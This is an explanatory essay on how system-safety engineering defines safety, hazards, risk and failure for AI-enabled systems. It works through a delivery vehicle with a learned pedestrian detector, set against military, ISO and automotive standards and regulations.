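# Safety as the absence of dangerous conditions in AI-enabled systems

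## Accidents, hazards, failures and learned components

System safety is the branch of engineering concerned with keeping machines, and the organisations that run them, from killing or injuring people, destroying property or damaging the environment. Its methods come largely from aviation, weapons programmes, nuclear power and the chemical industry. Engineers now build machine learning into many of the same kinds of machine, such as self-driving vehicles, avionics, medical imaging and mobile robots. An AI-enabled system is a whole system of this kind, including its hardware, software, people and procedures, in which a learned component performs at least one function. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard for safety work on American military equipment, likewise counts personnel, facilities, data and services as parts of a system, alongside hardware and software.

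Under one definition used in software engineering for machine learning, a system is safe when no failures or conditions make it dangerous. Engineers call such a condition a "hazard", but they do not all mean the same thing by the word, and the difference matters a good deal when a component has learned its behaviour from data.

### A delivery vehicle and its detector

An example is a small electric vehicle that carries parcels through a town at no more than 15 kilometres an hour, with nobody on board. A pedestrian detector, which is software trained on photographs, marks any people in each image from the vehicle's forward-facing camera. When it marks a person in the vehicle's path, a controller applies the brake. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop for robots in general: sensors supply observations, models select actions, controllers turn those into commands,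 and actuators move the body, which changes what the sensors pick up next. Some of these functions may be learned and others engineered by hand. In the delivery vehicle, only the detector is learned.

A programmer can write a rule that applies the brake when a marked person is closer than a set number of metres. Nobody knows how to write a comparable rule for recognising a person in an image, who might be wearing a raincoat, half hidden by a van, or pushing a bicycle. So the developers collect a large number of photographs and label the ones that contain pedestrians. The detector is a network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. As the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains, a training program compares the network's outputs with the labels, computes a score for the mistakes, and adjusts the parameters to reduce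 that score. The score is called the "loss function", which is unrelated to losses in the safety sense. It rarely reaches zero, and even a zero on the training photographs would not guarantee correct outputs for the images the camera takes on the street.

A learned model's rules, if they can be called rules, are spread across its parameters. An engineer cannot read through the parameters and discover that raincoats are missing; the National Academies call it impossible to inspect a large network's internals for gaps and errors. Engineers also lack an adequate specification to check the model against. *Safety*, a chapter in a textbook on building products with machine learning, points out that learned models have no meaningful functional specification and that developers sometimes cannot say what a correct output would be.

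The vehicle's builders also decide where it may drive. Its operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which they designed it to work, for example dry days, in daylight, on a list of named streets. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Diemert and Weber, 2022) describes a similar case, a parcel robot that may go out only in fair weather and only on chosen city-centre streets whose pavements look alike. Human supervisors and the robot's own checks keep it within those limits. The restriction reduces the uncertainty the robot has to handle, but also makes it less useful. Conditions within the limits can still change. If the city paints the edges of some pavements bright red, the robot may no longer be able to find them, even though it is on a permitted street in fair weather.

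### Losses and hazards

A loss is an outcome that those affected want to avoid, and an accident is the event that causes it. For the delivery vehicle, the obvious loss is a pedestrian's injury or death. In *STPA Handbook*, a guide to one method of hazard analysis, Leveson and Thomas (2018) let the people with a stake in the system decide which outcomes count as losses. These may include a failed mission or a damaged reputation, so a late parcel could count. The military standard uses the word "mishap" and limits it to events that cause unintentional death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment.

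A hazard comes before the loss, but definitions of it differ. The Department of Defense defines a hazard as a "real or potential condition that could lead to an ..." resulting in one of those harms. Nancy Leveson, an engineer whose work shaped much of the field, defines it more narrowly. She and Thomas describe a hazard as a "system state or set of conditions" that will lead to a loss when combined with a particular set of worst-case conditions in the environment.

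Suppose the developers trained the detector on photographs that included almost nobody in a wheelchair, so it often misses wheelchair users. The military wording allows an analyst to call the detector a hazard, because it is a real condition that could lead to a collision. That condition exists from the day the developers install the software, even while the vehicle is charging in its depot. By Leveson's definition, the hazard is the vehicle moving towards a person it has not detected. This is a state of the whole vehicle that may last only a few seconds, and it leads to a collision if the person stays where they are. The detector alone is not a hazard by this definition, because a parked vehicle with a bad detector will not run anyone over, even in the worst surroundings.

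The military wording permits this broad reading without requiring it. The same standard has a separate term, "causal factor", for a mechanism that triggers a hazard, so a careful analyst could classify the poor training as a causal factor and identify the same hazard as Leveson. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, lists the department's September 2023 amendments, which add a definition of civilian harm but leave the loose definition of a hazard unchanged. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and that a new edition was under consideration.

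Read literally, the military definition is also far too broad, because a delivery vehicle in motion is a condition that could lead to a mishap. Leveson and Thomas add the requirement that a hazard be a state the designers never want the system to enter. "Aircraft in flight" is therefore not a hazard, since an aircraft has to fly to be useful. Diemert and Weber make a similar point about their parcel robot, which would be safest if it never left the garage.

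*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) presents the restriction as a practical gain because it gives designers more freedom to remove hazards through design. The wheelchair case supports this. If the hazard is the vehicle's movement towards an undetected person, the builders can address it by adding a second sensor or lowering the speed, without changing the detector. Defining the hazard as the poorly trained detector would leave retraining as the only way to remove it. Since every trained model has weaknesses, a list of hazards that included all of them would never be finished. Leveson's definition therefore seems better for AI-enabled systems.

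### Why a hazard is neither the accident nor its cause

If the wheelchair user turns into a shop doorway a second before the vehicle arrives, the vehicle has been in a hazardous state but no loss occurs. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a chemical plant that releases a toxic gas on a day when the wind carries it away from the nearby town. They distinguish hazards from losses because designers cannot control everything that leads to a loss. Engineers can do something about a release from the plant, but not about the wind, and perhaps not about where the town is.

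Much therefore depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. Peter Ladkin, in an article on engineering definitions of hazard and risk, uses an airport to show how control determines the boundary. The manager can have snow cleared off the runway, so the runway's condition belongs to the system, but cannot control the weather, which belongs to the environment. For the delivery vehicle, the choice of streets is inside the boundary and the behaviour of pedestrians is outside it. Dobbe's example is software that predicts crime. An analyst who draws the boundary around the model will look for bias in its outputs but may miss the officers who act on them. Those officers make extra arrests in heavily policed districts, and the arrests are added to the data for the next round of training.

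Analysts also confuse hazards with their causes, which Leveson and Thomas list as a common mistake. "Brake failure", "hydraulic leak" and "operator is distracted" are all causes. If an analyst records them as hazards, the search stops at the parts somebody has already thought of. The chapter *Safety* describes a pavement delivery robot that is going too fast while not recognising pedestrians, and gives four possible causes: a wrong judgement of the right speed for the conditions, a wrong output from the detection model, a bug in the speed controller, or a malfunction in the brakes. An analyst who starts from the hazard can look for all four, and for others.

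By this standard, even "moving towards an undetected person" is slightly too specific, because "undetected" refers to the detector. Leveson and Thomas define the equivalent hazard for vehicles in general as a failure to keep a safe distance from obstacles, which also covers cases where the detector works but the brake fails. They allow analysts to break a broad hazard into narrower ones, and moving towards an undetected person is best understood as one of those.

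The same chapter calls a hazard necessary but not sufficient for an accident. Ladkin disputes that it is necessary. The argument starts from Leveson's 1995 definition, under which a hazard, together with conditions in the environment, leads "inevitably" to an accident. Ladkin then builds a toy world of three objects, with the first two making up the system and the third the environment. Each object can move from position 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, but never backwards. Only one object moves at a time, and every possible move is equally likely. The loss occurs when the first object is at 1, the second at 2 and the environment at 3. When both system objects are at 1 and the environment is at 3, its worst condition, two moves are possible. If the second object moves first, the loss occurs at once. If the first object moves first, the loss can never occur, because that object cannot return to 1.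 The accident has an even chance of happening on the next move but is not inevitable, so the state is not a hazard under the definition. The system can therefore have an accident without ever having been in a hazardous state.

The strict reading matters in practice for learned components because their mistakes are so often a matter of probability. For example, if the delivery vehicle's detector misses one wheelchair user in ten, the vehicle will probably stop when a wheelchair user is in front of it. A collision is not inevitable even then, so on the strict reading, driving with this detector is not a hazard either. The 2018 wording drops "inevitably" but keeps "will lead". One repair is to include the miss in the description of the state, as "moving towards an undetected person" does. Another is to change "will" to "can", so that a hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss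 when circumstances outside it are unfavourable. That definition is less precise and relies more on the requirement that a hazard be a state worth preventing.

### Risk

Risk is the probability of a loss combined with its severity. The military standard combines them in a grid. Severity runs from negligible to catastrophic, which includes any mishap that could kill someone, such as a collision with a pedestrian. Probability runs from frequent down to improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. A catastrophic mishap carries a serious risk if it is "remote" and a medium risk if it is "improbable", so rarity alone never makes the risk low. The level below "improbable" is "eliminated", for hazards that are no longer present. The standard does not let warnings, training or protective equipment qualify a hazard for that level.

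In Leveson's 1995 account, which Ladkin quotes, the probability depends on how likely the hazard is to arise, how likely it is to lead to an accident once it has arisen, and how long it lasts. If, to use invented figures, the delivery vehicle heads towards an undetected person once in 10,000 trips, and one in 20 of those episodes ends in a collision, there will be one collision per 200,000 trips. Training the detector better would make such episodes rarer. A lower top speed would not improve the detector, but it would give people more time to get out of the way and make the remaining collisions less severe.

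### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers usually distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect in a part or in its design. An error is an incorrect internal state that a fault produces. A failure occurs when a system or component stops doing what it is required to do. Leveson's definition of failure, as Ladkin quotes it, adds that the component must be unable to perform its intended function for a specified time and under specified conditions, so a brake that stops working under water has not failed if it was not meant to work there.

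In the delivery vehicle, a corroded connector on the brake's pressure sensor would be a fault. It might do no harm for months. An error occurs when the controller records normal pressure although the pressure is low. A failure occurs when the controller next tries to brake and the vehicle does not slow down.

The terms "fault", "error" and "failure" are harder to apply to the detector. When it misses a wheelchair user, no part has corroded or come loose. The nearest thing to a fault is the gap in its training photographs, and the error is the record in the vehicle's memory that the road ahead is empty. Whether the miss is also a failure depends on what the builders required. If they required the detector to find 99 of every 100 pedestrians, and it does, then one miss in 100 is within the requirement.

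## What the definition says, word by word

*Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning*, a workshop paper by Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff (2022), defines safety as "the absence of failures or conditions that render a system dangerous". The definition appears in a table of 35 quality requirements, nearly all of which have a one-sentence definition. A quality requirement, also called a non-functional requirement, concerns how well a system must do its work, while a functional requirement concerns what it must do. "Apply the brake when a marked person is within five metres" is a functional requirement for the delivery vehicle. Safety, accuracy and ease of maintenance are qualities.

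### Where the wording comes from

The list of qualities grew out of an interview study. In *Non-functional Requirements for Machine Learning*, Habibullah and Horkoff (2021) asked ten practitioners, six of them in Sweden, which qualities matter more or less once software contains machine learning. The interviewees relied on their own understanding of each word. Each interview lasted about half an hour, and the researchers reported that they had no time to go into specific definitions. The word "safety" therefore came out of the interviews without a definition.

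Habibullah and colleagues wrote the definitions themselves, drawing on their own experience and on research papers, websites, blogs and forums. The safety entry has no citation. They call the definitions preliminary and acknowledge that the entries do not consistently refer to models or data. The safety entry mentions neither, and would apply equally well to a machine without AI.

In the interviews for the doctoral thesis *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning Systems* (Habibullah, 2025), only three of the ten interviewees raised safety, nine times in all, while eight raised accuracy or correctness. One interviewee, a requirements engineer at an email company, thought that safety worries made companies afraid to use machine learning in place of software they could check. Another, a functional safety expert from the car industry, knew of no way yet to measure safety for machine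 learning.

A follow-up survey, open from September 2021 to April 2022, drew up to 30 usable responses. Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff (2023), in *Non-functional requirements for machine learning*, showed respondents the definitions and asked them to rate 25 qualities from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). Safety averaged 3.75 among academics, 3.89 among people in industry and 4.25 among those who worked in both. It ranked eighth overall, behind reliability, accuracy, integrity, traceability, security, consistency and reproducibility. Nobody rated it unimportant. Each group had only about eight to thirteen people, so the differences between them may not mean much. Respondents rated the importance of safety, not the definition, so the results are not evidence that practitioners accept its wording.

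The 2025 thesis does not change the definition. Habibullah proposes a new definition only for maintainability, and notes that safety often needs a definition specific to its context. She advises developers to adapt the general definitions to their own systems, and leaves a rigorous catalogue of definitions to future work. It would therefore be unfair to read the sentence as if a standards committee had debated every word. But a military standard has contained a very similar sentence for almost fifty years, and most of the difficulties apply to both.

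### The military wording

The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), a revision of a standard first issued in 1969, defined safety as "freedom from those conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness", or damage to or loss of equipment or property. The list of harms in the department's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000) also included damage to the environment. The present wording drops "those" and is otherwise the same. Green (2023) used the definition as the starting point for discussing AI in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, a conference talk on defence systems.

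In the current edition, which dates from 2012, the Department of Defense made the definitions mandatory for anyone who applies the standard. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a standards catalogue entry, lists the amended version of September 2023 as current. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a supplement to its safety instructions dated 1 May, still refers to the 2012 edition. Air Force staff had drafted a successor in January 2021. Green quotes its cover letter, which called the existing guidance "woefully lacking" on machine learning and AI. The draft added AI to the process for assuring software, but its scheme for grading the criticality of AI functions was unfinished.

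Unlike the 2022 definition, the military wording omits "failures" and lists the harms instead of using the word "dangerous". The list is an improvement because defining safety as the absence of whatever makes a system dangerous is close to circular. Anyone unsure whether the delivery vehicle is safe will be equally unsure whether it is dangerous, but an engineer can at least investigate whether it can cause death or injury.

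Both definitions are absolute, however. The military definition of a hazard covers any such condition, so safety in the military sense means freedom from all hazards, a standard hardly any useful machine would meet. The Department of Defense did not require this in practice, since the 2000 edition of its standard tells officials to review and formally accept the remaining hazards. In 1977 the department had described the aim of system safety work as the "optimum degree of safety" that effectiveness, time and cost allow, although freedom from all such conditions is not a matter of degree. The automotive standards avoid this mismatch by requiring only the absence of unreasonable risk.

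### "Failures or conditions"

The grammar of the 2022 definition leaves open whether "that render a system dangerous" belongs to "conditions" alone or to "failures" as well.

If the qualifier about danger applies only to "conditions", a safe system must have no failures of any kind and no dangerous conditions. The delivery vehicle would then be unsafe if the lamp in its parcel compartment burned out. It would also be unsafe if its motor died in the depot, although a vehicle that cannot move can do almost no harm. And if an engineer uses "failure" loosely, to include faults, a corroded connector that has never affected anything would make the vehicle unsafe.

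This reading also fits badly with another entry in the table. Habibullah and colleagues define fault tolerance as the ability to keep operating without interruption when one or more components fail. If the delivery vehicle has two brake controllers and the spare takes over when the main one fails, the vehicle still brakes for pedestrians. It no longer has a backup and needs repair soon, but it would be odd to say that it became unsafe when the spare took over as intended.

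It makes more sense to apply the phrase to both nouns, so that only dangerous failures and dangerous conditions count, and the lamp no longer matters. But the word "failures" then seems redundant. A dangerous failure is an event that puts the system into a hazardous state, and the ban on dangerous conditions already covers that state. For example, once the brake has failed, the vehicle is in the condition of having no working brake.

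A condition can last only a fraction of a second. The detector could miss a person in one image and find the same person in the next. Between the two images, the vehicle's record of the road would be wrong, and a wrong record is a condition. If it was too brief to affect the braking, it did not make the vehicle dangerous.

The extra word "failures" may still mislead readers. Someone who reads it first will probably start by looking for broken parts, but a shortage of wheelchair users in the training photographs is not a broken part and comes under the definition only through "conditions". The plural is useful because two conditions can be dangerous together when neither is dangerous alone. A detector that misses wheelchair users hurts nobody on an empty test track, and a busy pavement is not dangerous until something drives along it without detecting the people there. The military wording,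 which has only "conditions", covers everything that the sensible reading of the 2022 definition covers.

### Dangerous now, or liable to become so

"Dangerous" can describe what is happening now, or it can describe a disposition, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way if certain things happen. Fragility, for example, is a disposition. A wine glass on a shelf is fragile even though it is not breaking.

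On the state reading, a system is dangerous only while it is in a hazardous state. The delivery vehicle might be dangerous for three seconds, as it rolls towards a wheelchair user it has not detected, and safe for the rest of the week. On the disposition reading, a system is dangerous if it would enter a hazardous state in the circumstances it will encounter, so the same vehicle is dangerous all week, even while it is charging.

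Software that decides from moment to moment whether to slow the vehicle down needs the state reading. That reading is of little use to an official deciding whether the vehicle may go out the next day, because the vehicle is standing still when the decision is made. Approving a system means judging what it would do, so a definition of safety meant for engineers and regulators has to concern a disposition, the system's tendency to enter hazardous states. Such a definition still depends on an account of those states.

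The verbs in both definitions describe a disposition to cause harm. A gap in the training data "renders" a vehicle dangerous by giving it a lasting weakness, and the military wording concerns what "can" cause death. But almost anything can cause death in some circumstances, so the definitions need to specify which circumstances count. In 1977, the Department of Defense explained that fuel in an undesired location is a hazard "whereas the fuel itself is not". Fuel can burn anywhere, but whether it is a hazard depends on where it is and what is around it.

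ISO/IEC 15026 (1998), an international standard on integrity levels for systems and software, includes this limit in its definition. It treats safety as the expectation that, under defined conditions, a system will not lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. The phrase about leading to a state closely matches the disposition reading. However, "conditions" here means the circumstances of use, such as the delivery vehicle's dry days and named streets, whereas in the 2022 definition it means the things that must be absent.

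"Expectation" is the weak point of the definition. An owner who has never heard of the gap in the training photographs may sincerely expect no trouble, but that does not make the vehicle safer. Requiring the expectation to be justified improves the definition, but two identical vehicles could still differ in safety because only one manufacturer had tested its vehicle. Defining safety by expectation does reflect the fact that people cannot observe a disposition directly and have to infer it from evidence. But whether a vehicle is safe and whether anyone has good reason to believe so are separate questions, and a definition that merges them makes it hard to say that a well-supported judgement turned out to be wrong.

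### Absence of accidents or catastrophes

Other well-known definitions require the absence of harm itself, not of the conditions that lead to it. Leveson's 1995 book *Safeware* defines safety as freedom from accidents or losses. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines it as the absence of catastrophic consequences for the users and the environment.

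Both definitions name what people care about, since nobody minds a hazardous state for its own sake. But if they are read as descriptions of a system's record, a lucky system counts as safe. When the wheelchair user turns into a shop doorway just before the vehicle arrives, no accident occurs, and the vehicle's record is as clean as if it had braked. A vehicle that has never left the factory also has a perfect record. Leveson's own methods, however, direct engineers to find and control hazards before any accident happens. Her definition is best understood as a goal, and the absence of hazards as the means of reaching it.

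The 2004 definition also sets a threshold of severity. Avizienis and colleagues call a failure catastrophic when its harmful consequences outweigh the benefit of correct service by orders of magnitude or more. A death caused by a parcel vehicle clearly qualifies. A bruised shin might not, so a vehicle that regularly bruised shins could count as safe. It could not under the military wording, which includes injury of any kind.

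Avizienis and colleagues use "environment" for everything outside the system that it interacts with, including people. The delivery vehicle has nobody on board, and the pedestrians it passes are not its users, but this definition covers them as part of its environment. In the military definition, "environment" means the natural environment, and pedestrians are covered under death and injury.

### Three cases

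Three simple cases show how far these readings diverge. In the first, the delivery vehicle is parked on level ground in its depot, and a mechanic has disconnected the brakes. In the second, a vehicle with a poor pedestrian detector runs only between two warehouses on a fenced site, where rules keep people out while it is moving. The third is the detector alone, stored on disk as a file of parameters that no program is using.

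| Reading of "safe" | Parked, brakes disconnected | Poor detector, fenced site | Model file on a disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures of any kind | Unsafe, if disconnection counts as failure | Safe until any part fails | Safe |
| Not in a dangerous state now | Safe | Safe while nobody is inside the fence | Safe |
| Not disposed to enter a dangerous state | Unsafe if anyone can drive it away | Depends on whether the fence is part of the system | No answer |
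| No accidents or catastrophes so far | Safe | Safe if the record is clean | Safe |
| Expected not to endanger anyone under defined conditions | Unsafe for deliveries | Safe on the site only | No answer |

The parked vehicle is the clearest argument against the state reading. Nothing bad will happen until someone starts the motor, but any depot manager would call the vehicle unsafe, and would be right if the morning shift could simply take it out. If the mechanic locks the controls, tags them and keeps the key, the brakes are still faulty, but the vehicle is no longer likely to encounter a pedestrian. It is safer because of a procedure and the people who follow it. An analyst who leaves them out of the system has to judge the locked and unlocked vehicles equally safe.

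On the fenced site, the vehicle alone is disposed to run people over, because it would do so in any street, but the vehicle together with its fence, gate and rules is not. The site's owner controls all of these, which is a good reason to count them as part of the system. Counting them also makes it clearer what the owner needs to look after. If the gate is left open, the system is worse than before even though the detector is not. The 1998 definition leads to a similar conclusion by treating an empty site as one of the defined conditions, but someone must then check separately whether the site is still empty.

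The model file counts as safe under three of the five readings, but only because it has caused no accident and is in no dangerous state. The same would be true of a detector that missed every pedestrian. Under the disposition reading, we can't tell whether the file is safe until we know where it will be used. The same errors that might kill a person in the delivery vehicle would put some pictures in the wrong album in a program that sorts holiday photographs. A model that would cause harm in almost any program that loaded it is a harder case, because there is more reason to call the file itself dangerous. Even then, someone has to load it and connect it to something, and the harm it can do depends largely on what it is connected to.

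### What "system" must include

The 2022 definition is about a "system", so its scope depends on what that word covers. Habibullah and colleagues did not settle this, and practitioners disagreed. Eight of the ten people Habibullah and Horkoff interviewed in 2021 said they define qualities over the model, and only four mentioned the whole software (some gave more than one answer). In the later survey, 72 per cent chose the whole system and 17 per cent the model. Habibullah and colleagues used "whole system" to mean the model plus the software around it, so the second result is less reassuring about safety than it looks. The breakdown of a machine-learning system in Habibullah's thesis is similar. It lists training data, trained models, the code that loads and monitors them, data that arrives during use, and other software, but leaves out people and physical equipment, such as mechanics, brakes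 and fences.

That boundary is reasonable for a study of maintainability, which concerns how easily developers can change the code, but it is too narrow for safety. The Department of Defense had already drawn a better one in 1977, defining a system as the personnel, materials, tools, equipment, facilities and software used together in their intended environment to perform a given task.

For the delivery vehicle, the system has to include the detector and controller, the brakes and motor, the people who supervise and repair the vehicle, and the procedures they follow. The intended streets and weather must also be stated, because otherwise nobody can tell which dispositions matter. Pedestrians and other traffic can stay outside the system, though the builders have to allow for them. A good safety record on the fenced site therefore does not apply when the owner sends the vehicle into town.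 The hardware and the model file are the same, but the vehicle is now part of a different system, and somebody has to judge that system afresh.

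## No hazards, acceptable risk, or constraints met

Whoever judges the delivery vehicle for its new streets has to know how much danger the definition permits. Read literally, it permits none, and the main objection to it follows in four steps:

1. Every useful system can cause harm.
2. Whatever can cause harm contains a dangerous condition.
3. A safe system contains no dangerous condition.
4. Therefore no useful system is safe.

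It is hard to deny that anything that moves, cuts or heats carries some hazard. In *Managing Inherent Risk*, Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026) use the term "inherent risk" for the danger that remains when a vehicle or weapon operates in surroundings nobody can fully specify. Engineers can reduce this risk but never eliminate it.

The second step relies on a common definition of a hazard as any potential source of harm. ISO 12100, the international standard on machinery, uses that definition, and *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) lists a hot surface, a sharp edge and a heavy load as examples. An oven needs hot surfaces to bake bread, so it cannot be free of hazards under this definition. ISO 12100 defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, so an oven can still be safe under the standard.

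In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) examined a German regulation on permits for self-driving vehicles. One paragraph requires the authorities to revoke a permit if it becomes apparent that they cannot rule out hazards to life and limb. Taken at face value, this forbids such vehicles altogether, because nobody can ever rule out those hazards. Other passages accept the ordinary risk of local traffic, or require only that the vehicle be safer than one with a human driver. The reviewers object that manufacturers cannot tell which of these standards they have to meet.

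### Hazards that design can exclude

A defender of the definition can reject the second step. Leveson defines a hazard more narrowly as a state that the designers never want the system to enter, and being able to cause harm is not such a state. Nolte and colleagues similarly distinguish latent hazards, such as the possibility of hitting a pedestrian in traffic, from instantiated ones, which arise when a vehicle behaves wrongly near someone.

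Designers can sometimes exclude a hazardous state completely. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, gives the example of filling an airship with a gas other than hydrogen, so that the gas cannot catch fire whatever else goes wrong. Accidents can still happen without any hazard in this sense. For example, a cyclist could ride into the back of a delivery vehicle that always kept its distance from people.

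The reply works for hazards that engineers can name and remove, but it fails for the delivery vehicle's main hazard, which is moving towards a person it has not detected. A second sensor or a lower speed limit makes this happen less often or for less time, but only keeping the vehicle still or keeping people away from it rules it out. Nobody has a list of the images in which the detector will miss someone, so engineers cannot remove those cases the way the airship's builders can leave out a known gas.

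Leaving one hazardous state can also mean entering another. When an automated vehicle cannot determine what to do, the usual remedy is to stop, but stopping outside a fire station may delay a fire engine. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022) found in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* that engineers do not agree on what a "safe state" is. Most of the definitions they reviewed describe a condition of the system under analysis, and another describes a condition in which the vehicle and its occupants are safe, but neither kind covers the people waiting for the fire engine.

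Any vehicle that relies on a learned detector on public streets has some chance of entering a hazardous state. Extreme caution would reduce that chance, but as Nolte and colleagues point out, it would also sacrifice the mobility the vehicle is supposed to provide. A usable definition of safety has to allow some risk and give a way of deciding how much.

### Thresholds for risk

Most civilian safety standards set such a limit. The definition in IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, is "freedom from unacceptable risk", and ISO 14971, for medical devices, has the same wording. In ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, safety is the "absence of unreasonable risk". Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, set out the chain of definitions behind this phrase:

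- Harm is physical injury or damage to people, and severity is an estimate of its extent.
- A hazard is a potential source of harm that arises from malfunctioning behaviour.
- A hazardous event is a hazard combined with an operational situation.
- Risk, which as usual combines probability with severity, is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts".

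Suppose a defect can make the delivery vehicle's controller release the brake without a command. The hazard is that the vehicle rolls away. On a slope outside a school, this becomes a hazardous event that could kill a child, and the builders must make it rare enough that society would accept the remaining risk. In a level, empty yard, the same defect poses hardly any risk.

The threshold also answers the objection to the 2022 definition. If "dangerous" means "posing an unreasonable risk", the second step of the objection is false, because a condition can be capable of causing harm without being dangerous. But applying the definition then requires a judgement about which risks society accepts.

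That judgement varies with circumstances. Braun and colleagues discuss an air-defence missile that launches without a command and might land on civilians. They suspect that a society at peace would barely tolerate this risk, but that this might change dramatically under threat of attack. The civilian definition also needs an exception for weapons, because applied strictly it would require engineers to reduce the harm a missile does to its target. Braun and colleagues therefore exclude intended effects from safety work and leave them to military decisions and the laws of war.

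ISO 26262 is narrower than its definition of safety suggests. It leaves out damage to property and covers only malfunctions, though a companion standard, ISO 21448, extends the same threshold to systems that work as designed. Koopman and Widen say that car makers usually assess hazards one at a time, and that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to add up the results. In a hypothetical case, 200 unrelated hazards might each cause one death in ten million trips. Each could pass as reasonable, but together they would cause one in every 50,000.

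UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, considers a vehicle safe if its overall risk, after the builders have taken their precautions, is acceptable "as defined by the safety case". The losses that count include damage to property and the environment and harm to animals. The builder normally writes the safety case, and so has considerable latitude over what "safe" means. An independent assessor may object to a lax threshold, but would have to base the objection on something other than the definition.

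A more definite threshold is positive risk balance, which requires an automated vehicle to cause no more harm than human drivers would, and preferably less. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, trace this criterion to the ethics commission that advised Germany's transport ministry in 2017. The commission held that licensing automated systems was unjustifiable unless they promised "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving".

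Researchers disagree about how large the reduction should be. Koopman and Widen cite Kalra and Groves, who in 2017 popularised the idea of deploying vehicles once they are 10 per cent better than human drivers. They also cite Liu and colleagues, who suggested in 2018 that a vehicle four to five times as safe as a human driver might be tolerable, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement.

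A fair comparison is also hard to make. In Pennsylvania, deaths per mile differ by a factor of about five between the safest type of road, the turnpike, and the most dangerous. A fleet that kept to the turnpike could therefore have about a fifth of the death rate found on the most dangerous roads without driving any better. New safety equipment can also distort the comparison. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars that have 10 per cent fewer deaths than the average car only because of automatic emergency braking, while the computer drives worse than a person would in the same car. They call this a "risk subsidy". They also cite an analysis by Goodall, in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11 per cent more crashes with it on than with it off.

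It is not even clear which human the delivery vehicle should be compared with. A van driver, a cycle courier and a postal worker on foot could all deliver the same parcels, and the courier and the postal worker are unlikely to kill anyone. A vehicle that is much safer than the van driver might still be more dangerous than the other two.

### What the regulations mean by "safe"

Nolte and colleagues also reviewed the two main sets of rules for approving automated vehicles in Europe. UN Regulation 157 covers cars whose driver must be ready to take over, and EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers vehicles that need no driver within their operational design domain. Both documents define many terms, but neither defines safety or risk. Both refer throughout to the absence of unreasonable risk, and Nolte and colleagues judged this usage consistent enough for engineers to work with.

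Both regulations define "unreasonable" as an overall level of risk higher than that of a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". They combine the threshold in ISO 26262 with a comparison to human drivers. This comparison is stricter than one with average human driving, because the average includes drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones. The UN rules also refer to collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, which implies that some collisions are neither and that the rules tolerate them.

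It is less clear which harms count. The EU regulation seems to concern death and injury to people, while the UN regulation gives little indication. The reviewers found the most consistent approach in the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Under the Act, a vehicle travels safely if it travels "to an acceptably safe standard", and a minister must draw up principles for that standard. The principles must secure safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. The Act does not define safety or risk either.

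### Adding uncertainty

A threshold for risk assumes that somebody can estimate the risk, and Varshney questions this for machine learning. Varshney's 2016 paper opens by describing safety in terms of failures or conditions that render a system dangerous. It credits this wording, which Habibullah and colleagues later used, to a 2010 work by T. Ferrell. Varshney treats it as the ordinary meaning of safety across engineering, then draws a more exact definition from the philosophy of risk, in which safety means reducing or minimising both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events.

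An unwanted outcome counts as harmful only if its effect on people exceeds some threshold of severity, so a badly compressed video is not a safety matter. Risk is the expected severity of harm, which an analyst can calculate if the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of those probabilities, which more information could in principle remove.

Ordinary training deals with risk and largely ignores this uncertainty. Developers would like to find the model h with the lowest value of

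R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)],

where X is an input such as an image, Y is its correct label, L is the loss function that scores the model's mistakes, and E is the average over everything the model will encounter. They cannot calculate that average, because they do not know the probabilities of all possible images. They minimise the average score over m training examples instead:

R_emp(h) = (1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)].

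As m grows, the second quantity approaches the first, provided the examples come from the same distribution as the images in use. This may not be true for the delivery vehicle, for instance if the developers took all their photographs in summer. Even with the right distribution, rare cases may be almost absent. If 10 of 10,000 photographs show wheelchair users, a detector that misses all ten loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Varshney explains that where examples are this sparse, the model's output depends on assumptions built into the learning method and hardly at all on evidence.

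The mathematics also concerns long-run averages, while a real system makes a limited number of decisions. A diagnostic model that doctors use on a handful of patients may do far worse on them than its average suggests. Finally, the loss function L usually measures prediction error rather than the resulting harm, so missing a child at a crossing may add no more to the loss than missing an adult behind a fence.

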